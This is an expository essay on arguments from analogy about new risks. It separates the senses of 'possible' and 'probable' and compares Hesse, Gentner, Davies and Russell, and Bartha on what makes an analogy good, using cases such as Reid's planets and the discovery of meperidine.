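# Arguments from analogy about new risks: what they show to be possible and what they show to be probable

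## What is an argument from analogy, and what do "possible" and "probable" mean in it?

An argument from analogy starts from a similarity between two things and concludes that another feature of one also belongs to the other. People use such arguments in science, law and everyday life, mostly where nobody can yet test the conclusion directly, and also to judge dangers that have never occurred. A toxicologist assessing a new industrial fibre looks at what asbestos did. Physicists asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the planet for billions of years without destroying it. Some researchers draw on human evolution to argue about which goals trained artificial intelligence might acquire.

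In a much older example, unrelated to danger, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets may have living creatures. He pointed out that, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and get their light from it, that several have moons, and that some are known to turn on an axis. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites two later judgments of this argument. Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" in 1933 because its conclusion is so weak. John Stuart Mill gave it hardly any weight in 1843 because we know so few of the properties of other planets that might matter to life.

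Bartha uses Stebbing's and Mill's verdicts on Reid's argument to show that textbook rules for judging analogies can conflict. A modest conclusion makes an argument stronger, ignorance of the two things compared makes it weaker, and Reid's argument has both. But Stebbing and Mill were also judging different conclusions. Stebbing asked whether the resemblances support the claim that the planets may be inhabited, while Mill asked how much they add to the probability that the planets are inhabited. An argument can do well on the first question and badly on the second, so the two verdicts are compatible. Reid's wording does not settle which conclusion he meant, since elsewhere in the same book he calls it quite probable that the planets have living inhabitants, while admitting that we know nothing at all about them.

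### The form of the argument

Bartha gives the general form in three lines:

1. The source S resembles the target T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or some feature Q* that is similar to Q.

The source is the system we know, and the target is the less familiar one we want to learn about. The conclusion goes beyond the premises, so it can be false even when they are all true. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton, a philosopher of science, gives two examples of the form above, one with a true conclusion and one with a false one. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that were shaped and moved like mountain shadows on Earth, and correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. He also found depressions there that look like sea beds, but the conclusion that they hold water is false.

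In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing such arguments as tables, with one column for the source and one for the target. Here is Reid's argument, applied to Mars, in that layout. The last column gives the status of each row in Reid's day.

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Status in 1785 |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits the Sun | Orbits the Sun | Positive |
| Subject to gravity | Subject to gravity | Positive |
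| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis | Positive |
| Year of 365 days | Year of 687 days | Negative |
| Has a moon | Not known | Neutral |
| Supports life | Not known | Neutral (the feature inferred) |

The labels come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features that source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set in which they are known to differ. The neutral analogy is the set of source features that the target is not yet known either to share or to lack. The feature that the argument infers always starts in the neutral analogy.

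Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in the table. Horizontal relations run across a row and are similarities or differences between the two systems. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of a single system, and Hesse wrote that they are causal in most cases. Earth and Mars both turn on an axis, which is a horizontal relation. Any connection between the Earth's rotation, with its regular day and night, and its having life would be a vertical relation, which Reid's list of resemblances does not cover. Hesse's simplest example, reproduced in Bartha's *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), compares the Earth with the Moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere, and the question is whether the Moon has humans. The difference outweighs the similarity, even though there is one of each, because humans need air and do not obviously need a round planet.

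Cognitive scientists now define analogy in terms of relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. But surface resemblance also affects which analogies people find. In an experiment Gentner describes, participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a given situation and could draw on popular films they had seen. When the situation resembled a film in both surface and structure, 70 per cent used the film; when the surface resemblance was low, 30 per cent did. The precedent that first comes to mind for a new hazard may therefore be one that looks like it but works quite differently.

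For a new risk, the neutral analogy is usually the longest part of the table, and research shortens it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Niels Bohr's model of the atom. The model's early success showed real likenesses to hydrogen, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the untested features turned out to be differences. The Mars table has changed repeatedly. Astronomers discovered two Martian moons in 1877, which made the row for moons positive. Easwaran's review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* describes the later changes. The analogy lost much of its force when scientists learned that Mars lacks the atmosphere and liquid water that life on Earth depends on, and regained some when they found that Mars had both several billion years ago. Life in Antarctic ice and rock showed that the cold of Mars was not a decisive difference.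 If life on Earth began in tide pools, as was later conjectured, the moons count for little, because they are too small to have raised tides.

### Four senses of "possible"

Reid concluded that the planets *may* be inhabited, and people who warn of a new danger say that it *could* happen. People use words like these to make at least four different claims.

A harm is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. For example, it is logically possible for a perpetual-motion machine to overheat and burn down a town, even though such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

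An event is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Those laws alone do not prevent the asteroid Apophis from striking the Earth in 2029, so a strike is physically possible. But astronomers have measured the asteroid's orbit well enough to know that it will miss, so nobody needs to prepare for a strike.

A harm is a bare possibility if nothing we know rules it out. Suppose a company invents a food dye, and no one has studied whether eating it damages hearing thirty years later. No evidence suggests that it does, and none rules it out. Calling the damage a bare possibility only describes what we know. The dye's chemistry may make the damage physically impossible without anyone having discovered this. The less we know about a thing, the more bare possibilities there are. We know so little about the dye's effect on hearing that it is also a bare possibility that the dye improves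 it.

A possibility is serious if it has enough initial support to deserve investigation. Philosophers call a claim with this kind of support prima facie plausible. If the dye's molecule turns out to resemble a drug that damages the inner ear, deafness becomes a serious possibility rather than just one of the many things the dye might conceivably cause.

An analogy can move a claim from bare to serious possibility, as one did for Joseph Priestley in 1769. He knew that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, and that a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravitational force inside itself. Since gravity weakens with the square of the distance, he suggested that electrical force does too. As Bartha points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many other laws were compatible with what anyone knew about electricity at the time. The analogy gave physicists a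 reason to investigate this one, but it did not show how likely the law was to be true.

### Credence and frequency

In these arguments, "probable" can refer to either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is a share of cases, such as the proportion of large dams that have failed. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true).

A frequency can be calculated only from repeated cases, and claims about new risks often have none. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a related point about general laws in his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903). If we could inspect one universe after another, we could count the proportion in which a law holds. Since we cannot, Peirce could not say what the frequency of a law's being true would be a frequency of. A claim about a single case, such as the claim that Mars is inhabited, raises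 a similar problem. We could count inhabited planets within some wider class, but the proportion would depend on which class we chose. Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability*, set the frequency theory aside to study partial belief in its own right. Probability in the sense of partial belief can apply to an event that has never happened.

A credence changes as evidence comes in. The credence held before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the standard rule for revising it, Bayes's theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

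odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, a test result might be ten times as probable if the dye is harmful as if it is harmless. The same result should raise one person's credence in harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and another's from 1 in 5 to about 71 per cent.

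Mill held that each likeness between two things makes the conclusion of an analogy between them somewhat more probable, unless we know that the likeness has no bearing on it. But a conclusion that was very improbable to begin with can still be very improbable afterwards. Keynes saw that simpler reasoning from repeated instances also depends on the starting probability. In *Pure Induction*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, he argued that further instances can strengthen a generalisation only if it already has some finite probability from another source. A prior probability of zero stays at zero because updating on new instances multiplies it.

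### Two readings of "plausible"

Bartha calls the conclusion of an analogical argument "plausible", and he distinguishes two meanings of the word. On the probabilistic reading, plausibility is a rational credence and comes in degrees. This is Mill's reading, on which each shared feature raises the credence. On the modal reading, a claim is plausible if it passes an initial screening and so merits investigation, and no degree is involved. This is the sense of "serious possibility" in the dye example. Bartha reads Priestley's argument and nearly all individual analogies in mathematics this way. A mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter may guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The comparison makes the guess worth trying to prove, and a figure for its probability would add little. Bartha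 suggests that Reid's argument is perhaps better read as aiming at a probability.

Actual arguments often blur the two. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and went on to ask whether the hypothesis would explain a large number of facts. The wording is probabilistic, but the use he made of it was to justify a trial. (Some historians dispute this account of Darwin's reasoning.)

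Bartha thinks we need both readings and advises keeping them apart. Someone who works with credences may assign a hypothesis a certain probability because it has passed the screening, but in Bartha's view the probability does not explain why it passed. Translating between the two vocabularies is hard in any case. For example, counting a claim as seriously possible whenever its probability exceeds some small threshold would not separate the claims worth investigating from the rest. Each ticket in a million-ticket lottery has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and nobody has grounds for investigating whether a particular ticket will win. Yet a scientist might reasonably investigate a mechanism of harm that she thinks is less likely than that, if an analogy gives it some support and a test is cheap. A threshold low enough to include the mechanism would also include every ticket.

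Easwaran argues that an analogy often can't be used in Bayes's theorem the way a test result can, because it consists mostly of facts people already knew and so often provides no new evidence. On his account of Bartha's theory, an analogy marks its conclusion as worth investigating and may help set the prior, but it does not confirm the conclusion. To partly connect the readings, Easwaran proposes representing a person's incomplete knowledge by a range of priors and calling a claim plausible if the analogy allows some of them to be fairly large. This keeps plausibility connected to probability, but the range can also include tiny priors, so a plausible harm might still be very improbable.

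An argument from asbestos to a new fibre, or from evolution to AI, may try to show only that nothing rules the harm out, or it may try to show that the harm deserves investigation or that we should assign it a probability near some particular figure. Listeners will worry too much if they mistake a serious possibility for a forecast, or too little if they dismiss it because it came without a number. We therefore need to know which of these conclusions an analogy can support by itself, and what else we would have to know about the source and the target to get from "this could happen" to "this is likely".

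## When does an analogy show that something is possible?

The owner of a wine glass knows that it could break, even if it never has. One explanation is that she has seen a similar glass break. Schoonen (2022), in *Possibility, relevant similarity, and structural knowledge*, sets out this reasoning in four steps:

1. x has property P. (The old glass broke.)
2. So x could have P, because whatever is actual is possible.
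3. x and y are relevantly similar with respect to P. (The old glass and the new one are alike in the ways that matter to breaking.)
4. So y could have P. (The new glass could break.)

Here x is the source and y is the target. Step 1 is an observation, which we can check like any other. Step 2 cannot go wrong, because anything that has happened was possible. The inference from one glass to the other can go wrong only at step 3, the similarity premise.

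The premise is risky because similarities are easy to find. Schoonen quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others. In Schoonen's example, a cat and a pillow are both black, soft and made of atoms. The pillow is an artefact, but it does not follow that the cat could be one, because colour and softness have no bearing on whether something is an artefact. A man whose neighbour has broken a leg, however, can reasonably conclude that he could break his own, since both are human, have legs and sometimes play sports. Having legs bears on whether someone can break one. A similarity is relevant when the shared feature bears on whether the property in question occurs.

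The argument concludes only that y *could* have P, so its premise is easier to satisfy than it would be in a forecast. Suppose the old glass broke because someone dropped it on a stone floor, while the new one stands at the back of a cupboard. That difference greatly affects how likely the new glass is to break this year, but not whether it can break. The argument that it can break requires only that the two glasses be similarly brittle, so it doesn't show how often such glasses break.

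### Birds and flying machines

An existence proof is an actual instance showing that a kind of thing can occur. A standard example is birds, which show that flight is possible. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) describes how people once argued confidently that flying machines could not leave the ground and were proved wrong within their lifetimes. Whether the existence of birds had already refuted them depends on exactly what they were claiming.

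A single sparrow refutes the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly. The refutation uses only steps 1 and 2, so the sparrow does not have to resemble anything else. The sparrow also refutes any argument against flying machines that would apply equally to sparrows, such as the argument that a machine must stay on the ground because it weighs more than the air it displaces.

The claim that a particular machine can fly is about a different object, so it needs the similarity premise. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, roughly twenty times as much as the heaviest flying birds, and flight gets harder with size. If every length of a bird doubled while its shape and density stayed the same, its weight would go up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing would have to carry twice the load. Because lift increases with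 the square of airspeed, the larger bird would have to fly about 1.4 times as fast and would need about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. Muscle does not become more powerful per kilogram as an animal grows. Someone who knew only that birds fly therefore could not tell whether a 340-kilogram machine could.

She would have had to know what flight depends on to infer from birds that an aeroplane was possible. A wing of any material can lift its load if it moves through the air fast enough, and something has to power that motion. An engine with enough power for its weight can replace a bird's muscles. Feathers and flapping are not necessary for flight, since aeroplanes fly without them, and they are not sufficient, since ostriches have feathers and can flap their wings but cannot fly. But anyone who knew this about wings and engines could have worked out, without ever having seen a bird,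 that an aeroplane would fly.

Schoonen (2020), in *Tales of Similarity and Imagination*, distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from technological possibility, which is what our current technologies allow. A sparrow shows that the laws of nature allow flight, but it is no evidence about whether the engines of 1900 could power an aircraft.

A known hazard can serve as an existence proof. Asbestos causes cancer, so at least one kind of mineral fibre can, but this does not by itself show that a particular new fibre can.

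### Learning from what has happened to similar things

In *Similarity and Possibility* (2017), the philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes develops the similarity argument into a general account of how we know about possibilities that have never been realised. She proposes that we extrapolate from what has happened to similar things, which she calls "epistemic counterparts". An assassin shot President Kennedy, but we know that he could have died of a heart attack because other people have. Epistemic counterparts are evidence of a possibility but don't create it, because a wooden table can break whether or not any other table ever has.

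When we infer that one table can break because another did, we rely on a general principle, for example that wooden tables can break. We reach this principle by induction from the wooden things we have seen break, and then apply it to the table that hasn't. It is a linking generalisation, a fact or regularity that covers both source and target and would justify carrying a feature from one to the other. The method therefore relies on nature being uniform, so that similar things respond in the same way to the same treatment. Wallner (2023), in *The Problem of Modal Epistemic Friction, Similarity, Essence and Induction*, points out that this raises David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify a belief in uniformity without already assuming it. That problem affects everything we learn from experience, so it gives no special reason to distrust analogies.

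A more practical difficulty is finding the right generalisation. For tables, Roca-Royes uses the principle that objects made in similar ways from the same materials can be affected in similar ways. Wallner shows that this principle fails for Kennedy, because just after the shooting his corpse consisted of much the same material as the living man, but a corpse cannot die of a heart attack. So the similarity that matters depends on which possibility we are asking about. Wallner also imagines someone who has seen only white things break. Induction alone might lead her to conclude that whiteness makes things breakable, but she avoids this mistake because she knows something about how colours work.

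Roca-Royes thinks that her method leaves some questions open, such as whether a cow could have been naturally purple. A few animals are naturally purple, but none are mammals, and all are genetically distant from cows. In 2017 she wrote that she tended to believe a purple cow was possible, though less confidently than she believed her table could break, and that her evidence might fall short of knowledge. In *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (2023), she argues that the limitation comes from the available evidence, not the method. She thinks that if about 80 per cent of furred mammal species had purple members, we could infer that a brown cow could have been purple.

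We can push back some of these limits by creating new cases and observing them, but we will never remove others. For instance, Roca-Royes doubts that we could ever learn by induction whether a person could have come from a different sperm and egg. We would need a world in which the same person was born more than once and remembered it, and we have no way to produce one.

A missing precedent is not evidence that something is impossible. Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, gives the example of a horse called Joey. Other horses of his breed and size have jumped 1.3 metres, so we may conclude that he could. No horse is known to have cleared 2.55 metres (the record she cites is 2.47), so on Roca-Royes's account we should remain agnostic about whether Joey could. Sjölin Wirling then considers a virus that nobody has yet observed in humans,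 where there are no data on the wide spread of any similar virus. Scientists who had only precedents would not be justified in believing either that a particular pattern of spread is possible or that it is impossible.

### Do we have to know the mechanism first?

Schoonen's objection to similarity accounts is that we can know two things are relevantly similar only if we already know what the property depends on, not just which features usually accompany it. The more people there are on a railway platform, the sooner the next train tends to arrive, but filling the platform at three in the morning will not bring a train. Someone who cannot distinguish causes from features that merely accompany the property does not know whether her argument is like the one about the broken leg or the one about the cat.

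Some computer programs find analogies by matching patterns of relations, without regard to what the relations are about, so they seem to be a counterexample. Schoonen replies that a person who understands the subject has first chosen the relations and coded them in, which human reasoners have to do themselves.

If we do know what the property depends on, it is unclear why we need the source, as with the aeroplane. *Modal Empiricism and Knowledge of De Re Possibilities*, a critique of Roca-Royes, includes the objection that her account can hardly be stated without making the source redundant. Schoonen takes an answer from earlier work by Davies. In the example, Sam and Blake each own a 1986 truck of the same make. Blake knows that make, model, year and condition determine what a used truck is worth, but not what hers is worth. When she learns that Sam's is worth $500, she can conclude that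 hers is worth about the same, though she cannot conclude from the colour of Sam's white truck that hers is white too. She already knew which features matter, and she learns from Sam's truck what value goes with them.

Schoonen considers three ways a defender of similarity accounts might respond. One is to accept that causal knowledge comes first and claim only that knowledge of possibility is built on it. Schoonen finds this too modest because it doesn't explain how we ultimately come to know what is possible.

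Another option is to explain the causal knowledge as well. On many theories, saying that one event caused another means that the second had to follow, or that it would not have happened without the first. Causal knowledge then already includes knowledge of what must or would happen, which is close to what the account was supposed to explain. Other theories treat causation as only regular succession, but they have trouble distinguishing causes from events that regularly come first without causing what follows, such as a crowd gathering on a platform before a train arrives.

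These two responses matter more to philosophers than to people who assess risks, since a toxicologist can use what her field knows about causes without explaining how causal knowledge is possible. The remaining response, which bears directly on her work, is that people may not need to know the mechanism if they assume that things of the same kind share some hidden nature that produces their common properties. Schoonen cites experiments in which participants had to extend what they knew about one thing, such as a shark, to another. They might have to choose between a dolphin, which looks like a shark, and a clown fish, which belongs to the same kind. Participants favoured kind over appearance. This shortcut often works for familiar kinds, but it may be unclear which kind a new hazard belongs to. Schoonen leaves it to defenders of the idea to explain why beliefs formed this way would be justified.

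From a young age, people come to believe that something is possible because it resembles a known event. Goulding and Friedman (2020), in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events when they are similar to a known event*, tested 120 children aged 4 to 6. They told some of the children an improbable fact, such as that a person has a pet elephant, and others an ordinary one, such as that a person has a pet dog. Then they asked whether a person could have a pet zebra. Five- and six-year-olds mostly said yes to such questions after improbable facts and no after ordinary ones, while four-year-olds mostly said yes after both. None of the facts included information about how the event could come about.

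Goulding and Friedman acknowledge that the children may simply have felt pressure to agree with strange statements. However, five- and six-year-olds in the thesis *Beyond causality* did not accept improbable events that were unlike the known one, or impossible events that were like it, which counts against this explanation. Adults may reason in a similar way. Most agree that a person could live to 120 but not to 200. Goulding and colleagues doubt that many adults know of a biological reason for this, and suggest that they compare these ages with the greatest ages they have heard of. If so, a vivid precedent can convince an audience that a new danger is possible even when neither the audience nor the speaker knows whether the resemblance is relevant.

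### Building a substitute for the missing precedent

When no similar case exists, scientists can sometimes make one. Sjölin Wirling extends Roca-Royes's account by treating scientific models as epistemic counterparts. One of her examples is a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay. Suppose engineers want to know whether a plan to secure more fresh water could disturb the Bay's ecosystem. The model has to match the Bay in initial salinity and in tidal and river flows, but not in surface tension. Whatever happens in the model has actually happened, so steps 1 and 2 of the similarity argument apply to the model as they did to the broken glass.

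When x is a computer model, "x has P" has to be read more loosely, because a simulated epidemic doesn't infect anyone. Sjölin Wirling takes it to mean that the model has a feature corresponding to P. Scientists worried about the new virus could build a model of the population and see whether the feared pattern of spread occurs in it under realistic constraints. If it does, and the model is a good one, they are justified in concluding that the pattern is possible in the real population.

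Writing such a program is more demanding than imagining an outbreak. Anyone can picture a purple cow without considering how its hair would get the pigment, and Peter van Inwagen has complained that such pictures are hardly evidence of possibility. A program will not run until its author has filled in the details, which other people can then inspect. Roca-Royes is sympathetic to extending her account to models. She adds that it never excluded them, and that a model can differ greatly from its target as long as the two are similar in the relevant respect.

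But modellers still have to know what that respect is. If the virus can spread by a route nobody has thought of, the model will leave it out. Sjölin Wirling grants that the relevant features are sometimes hard to identify, especially when data or theory are scarce, and leaves open how we identify them.

Models are still useful when scientists know only part of the mechanism, because they can vary the part they don't know. Suppose nobody knows how long people with the virus stay infectious. Epidemiologists could run the model with periods of two, five and ten days. If a large outbreak occurs only in the ten-day runs, they have learned that whether one is possible may depend on the infectious period, which doctors can measure in the first patients. The runs alone don't show that a large outbreak is possible in the real population.

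### What remains when the mechanism is unknown

If Schoonen is right, analogies help least with the newest dangers, because assessors who do not know how the source causes harm cannot establish that the target is relevantly similar to it. If they know the whole mechanism and know that the target has it, they hardly need the source. Analogies are most useful to people in Blake's position, who know which features matter but not what those features lead to.

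For example, suppose pharmacologists know that a drug's effect on hearing depends on one part of its molecule, and they find the same part in the food dye from the previous section, but do not know what long exposure to that part does. If patients who took the drug for years went deaf, their cases supply the missing fact, and the pharmacologists have good reason to think the dye could cause deafness too.

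A new object can work by a familiar mechanism. An airliner model that has not yet flown has never crashed, but everyone knows that it could, because it will stay up the same way older airliners do and can lose lift or power as they can. Judging what is possible becomes difficult when the mechanism is unfamiliar, or when nobody can tell whether it is.

Now suppose that the dye and the drug share part of their molecules, but nobody knows how the drug damages hearing. The drug is still an existence proof that a swallowed chemical can cause deafness. It does not show that the laws of nature allow this dye to do so, because the shared part may have nothing to do with the damage. The analogy therefore leaves the dye causing deafness as a bare possibility, which it already was. This is no reason to think the dye is safer, because nobody has shown that the shared part is harmless.

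For the harm to become a serious possibility, we need some reason to think that the shared part matters, but we don't need to know the mechanism. If several other drugs with the same part also damage hearing, and closely related drugs without it do not, then the part probably has something to do with the damage. Schoonen calls this "mere structural knowledge" and does not think it enough to justify the conclusion of a similarity argument. It can still justify testing the dye, because we can run a test without believing the conclusion, and the test may show whether the similarity is relevant. Hesse and Bartha have both proposed criteria for how much we need to know about the shared features before we should take an analogy seriously.

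## What makes one analogy better than another?

In 1934 the German pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds that he hoped would relieve muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice hold their tails in a stiff S-shaped curve. Walther Straub had described this posture in mice given morphine in 1911, and had reported that related plant compounds did not cause it. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also relieve pain, as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it relieves pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

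A lucky guess can also turn out to be true, so the success of the conjecture does not show that the argument for it was good. To judge the argument we have to go by what Schaumann could have known in 1934:

| Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) | Status in 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Curves a mouse's tail into an S | Curves a mouse's tail into an S | Positive |
| Comes from opium poppies | Comes from a laboratory | Negative |
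| Relieves pain | Not known | Neutral (the feature inferred) |
| Is addictive | Not known | Neutral |

Nobody then knew how morphine relieves pain or why it affects the tail. The two molecules share part of their structure, but the similarity is not obvious, and Schaumann described it only in 1940. He therefore knew less about which similarities mattered than Blake in the truck example, who knew which features determine a truck's value. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several accounts of what makes an analogy good, and these lead to different verdicts on Schaumann's argument.

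### Counting similarities

According to the usual textbook guidelines, an analogy gets stronger with each relevant similarity between source and target and weaker with each difference. Causal connections and shared structure count for more than superficial similarities, and several analogies that support the same conclusion are better than one.

It is hard to judge Schaumann's argument by counting similarities and differences. Both drugs curve the tail, but they differ in origin and in most of their structure. Both also consist of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, which could count as one similarity, as four, or as none because so many other substances do too. Anyone who wants a particular result can list more similarities or more differences.

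Even if we agreed on how to count similarities, the count would not be enough to tell us which analogies are better. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), imagine someone who has closely examined a single red robin. Its legs are longer than its beak, and its beak has a scratch. She can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratched beak. The two birds are equally similar in both cases, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why one inference is better than the other. Likewise, morphine and meperidine are equally similar whether we infer that meperidine relieves pain or that some plant contains it.

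The guideline about relevance would separate these inferences, but it gives no method for identifying what is relevant. Without one, a rule that gives some weight to every similarity will support absurd conclusions. Bartha takes an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who compared swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. For instance, in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason at all to expect lines of equal length to do so.

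The guidelines are mostly for judging how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion, so they suit arguments that something is probable. Mill, Keynes and Carnap each tried to express this support mathematically. The guidelines are less useful to someone who wants to know only whether a conclusion deserves investigation.

### Hesse's three conditions

Mary Hesse, who introduced the tables, proposed in 1966 that an acceptable analogy in science must meet three conditions, which Bartha summarises:

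- **Observable likeness:** the source and the target share features that people can observe without a theory.
- **Causal connection:** in the source, the features are causally related to one another in some scientifically acceptable sense.
- **No essential difference:** the target is not known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations.

The earlier argument for humans on the Moon fails on the last condition, since the Moon has no atmosphere. Schaumann's argument does better, because anyone can see a curved tail and nobody knew of an essential difference between the drugs. The causal condition is harder to apply because neither the curved tail nor the pain relief causes the other. At most, morphine does something to the nervous system that causes both. Hesse described what she was looking for as "a tendency to co-occurrence", and two effects of the same cause do tend to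 occur together, so Schaumann's argument meets the condition if that tendency is enough.

If a correlation between features is enough to support an analogy, it is unclear why Hesse's condition requires a causal connection. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" he studied in the laboratory, such as giving light of the same colour, moving swiftly along a crooked path, melting metals and killing animals. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, and Franklin thought it would probably attract lightning too. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. He knew that the twelve features and the attraction to points went together in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal connection between them. Bartha concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a strong correlation can be enough to make an analogical argument plausible. Hesse's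 condition therefore excludes Franklin's good argument, unless the condition is read so loosely that nobody has to know a cause.

The other conditions are also too strict in places. Mathematicians get good conjectures from analogies between things that have no observable likeness in Hesse's sense. As for essential differences, physicists once learned a great deal about how heat spreads by comparing it to a fluid. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, and Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable. The difference matters in a steam engine, which turns heat into work, but much less in an iron bar heated at one end. Bartha objects that we can't say which differences are essential until we know what the analogy is for.

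Hesse's conditions are still better than counting similarities, because an argument that cites many similarities can fail them completely. She had no theory of how much support an analogy gives. *The Material Theory of Induction* adds that when she asked whether an analogy makes a conclusion reasonable, she meant only whether it makes one hypothesis more reasonable than another. An analogy that meets her conditions therefore supports treating its conclusion as a serious possibility.

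### Gentner's structure mapping

Gentner's definition of analogy as a shared system of relations goes back to structure mapping, a theory she published in 1983. "The Sun attracts the Earth" states a relation between two objects. "The Earth orbits the Sun because the Sun attracts it" states a higher-order relation, which connects two relations of that kind. An analogy is systematic if it matches many connected relations, including some of higher order, and the more systematic it is, the more plausible the inferences drawn from it. A computer program that Gentner and her colleagues built on the original theory scores analogies by how their relations match and connect, regardless of what the relations are about.

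Schaumann's analogy scores poorly by this standard. In 1934 it was known that injecting either drug curves a mouse's tail, but no known system of relations connected the tail to pain. Someone could describe both drugs as acting on the nerves in some unidentified way that curves the tail and relieves pain. The match would then look more systematic, but nobody would have learned anything about the drugs.

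Isolated resemblances can be good evidence. Archaeologists found odd markings on the necks of ancient Moche clay pots in the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today make similar marks to identify their own pots when several potters share a kiln. Because the marks look alike, researchers inferred that the Moche marks probably had a similar purpose.

More seriously, a closer match can make the conclusion less likely. In 1993 Christopher McKay pointed out that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes and suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Because present-day Mars shares the lakes' cold, the argument for life there today scores higher under structure mapping than the argument for life on ancient Mars. But cold hinders life, and ancient Mars was probably the better place for it. Bartha uses the example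 to show that a score based on structure doesn't account for whether a shared factor promotes or prevents the outcome. A shared obstacle can still help to show that an outcome is possible, as the Antarctic microbes do for life on a cold Mars, but not that it is probable.

Ignoring what a shared factor does could be dangerous in a risk assessment. Suppose a chemical plant exploded despite having a pressure-relief valve, and engineers are comparing it with two new plants that are identical except that only one has such a valve. The plant without the valve is more likely to explode, even though it is less like the one that exploded.

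A defender of structure mapping could add to the description of the lakes that cold hinders life. But the improvement would then come from knowing what cold does to microbes, and nobody can learn that from the pattern of the match. Like counting similarities, systematicity yields a degree of plausibility, and the theory has no rule for converting that degree into a credence.

### Determination rules

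Davies and Russell looked for background knowledge that would make an analogy's conclusion follow with certainty. If we know that every drug that curves a mouse's tail in this way relieves pain, we can deduce that meperidine does. But then we don't need the comparison with morphine, because the general rule and meperidine's effect on the mouse's tail are enough. Davies and Russell therefore added a requirement they call non-redundancy, which says that the background knowledge must not yield the conclusion without information about the source, in this case morphine.

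They meet both requirements with what they call a determination rule. In its simplest form, where P is the shared feature and Q the inferred one, it is

(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x)).

In words, either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has Q. Applied to Schaumann's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. Either all drugs that curve a mouse's tail in this way relieve pain, or none of them do.
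2. Morphine curves the tail and relieves pain, so it is false that none of them do.
3. Therefore all of them do.
4. Meperidine curves the tail, so it relieves pain.

The argument is valid, and it needs the morphine example at step 2. The rule also determines which similarities are relevant. In another of Davies and Russell's examples, a computer program has to work out the native language of Jack, who is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is British, two inches shorter, and speaks English. The program has a rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it infers from Jill that Jack speaks English and ignores Giuseppe, even though he is more like Jack in sex and height.

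The rule is hard to know. Schaumann had no good grounds for thinking that all drugs that make the tail curve must have the same effect on pain, since morphine was the only well-known example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is normal in drug research. Scientists test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted, so they cannot start with a list of everything that determines the reaction. Justifying the rule is then at least as hard as justifying the analogy. Davies and Russell acknowledge that they have not settled how people or machines should acquire such rules. They suggest deducing them from other known facts or inferring them from many cases, but both methods require knowledge that is scarce when a hazard is new.

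Making the argument deductive does help show where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a pharmacologist who knows what morphine does gives the rule a credence of 0.3. The conclusion follows from the rule and facts she already accepts, so she must give it a credence of at least 0.3. But the deduction doesn't show that 0.3 was the right credence for the rule. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) defines a statistical counterpart of determination, called uniformity, for cases where the known features only partly fix the outcome. With that kind of background knowledge, an analogy can support a probability.

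### Bartha's articulation model

In his articulation model, Bartha examines the connection within the source before comparing the source with the target. The model has two principles. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the one we want to infer. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

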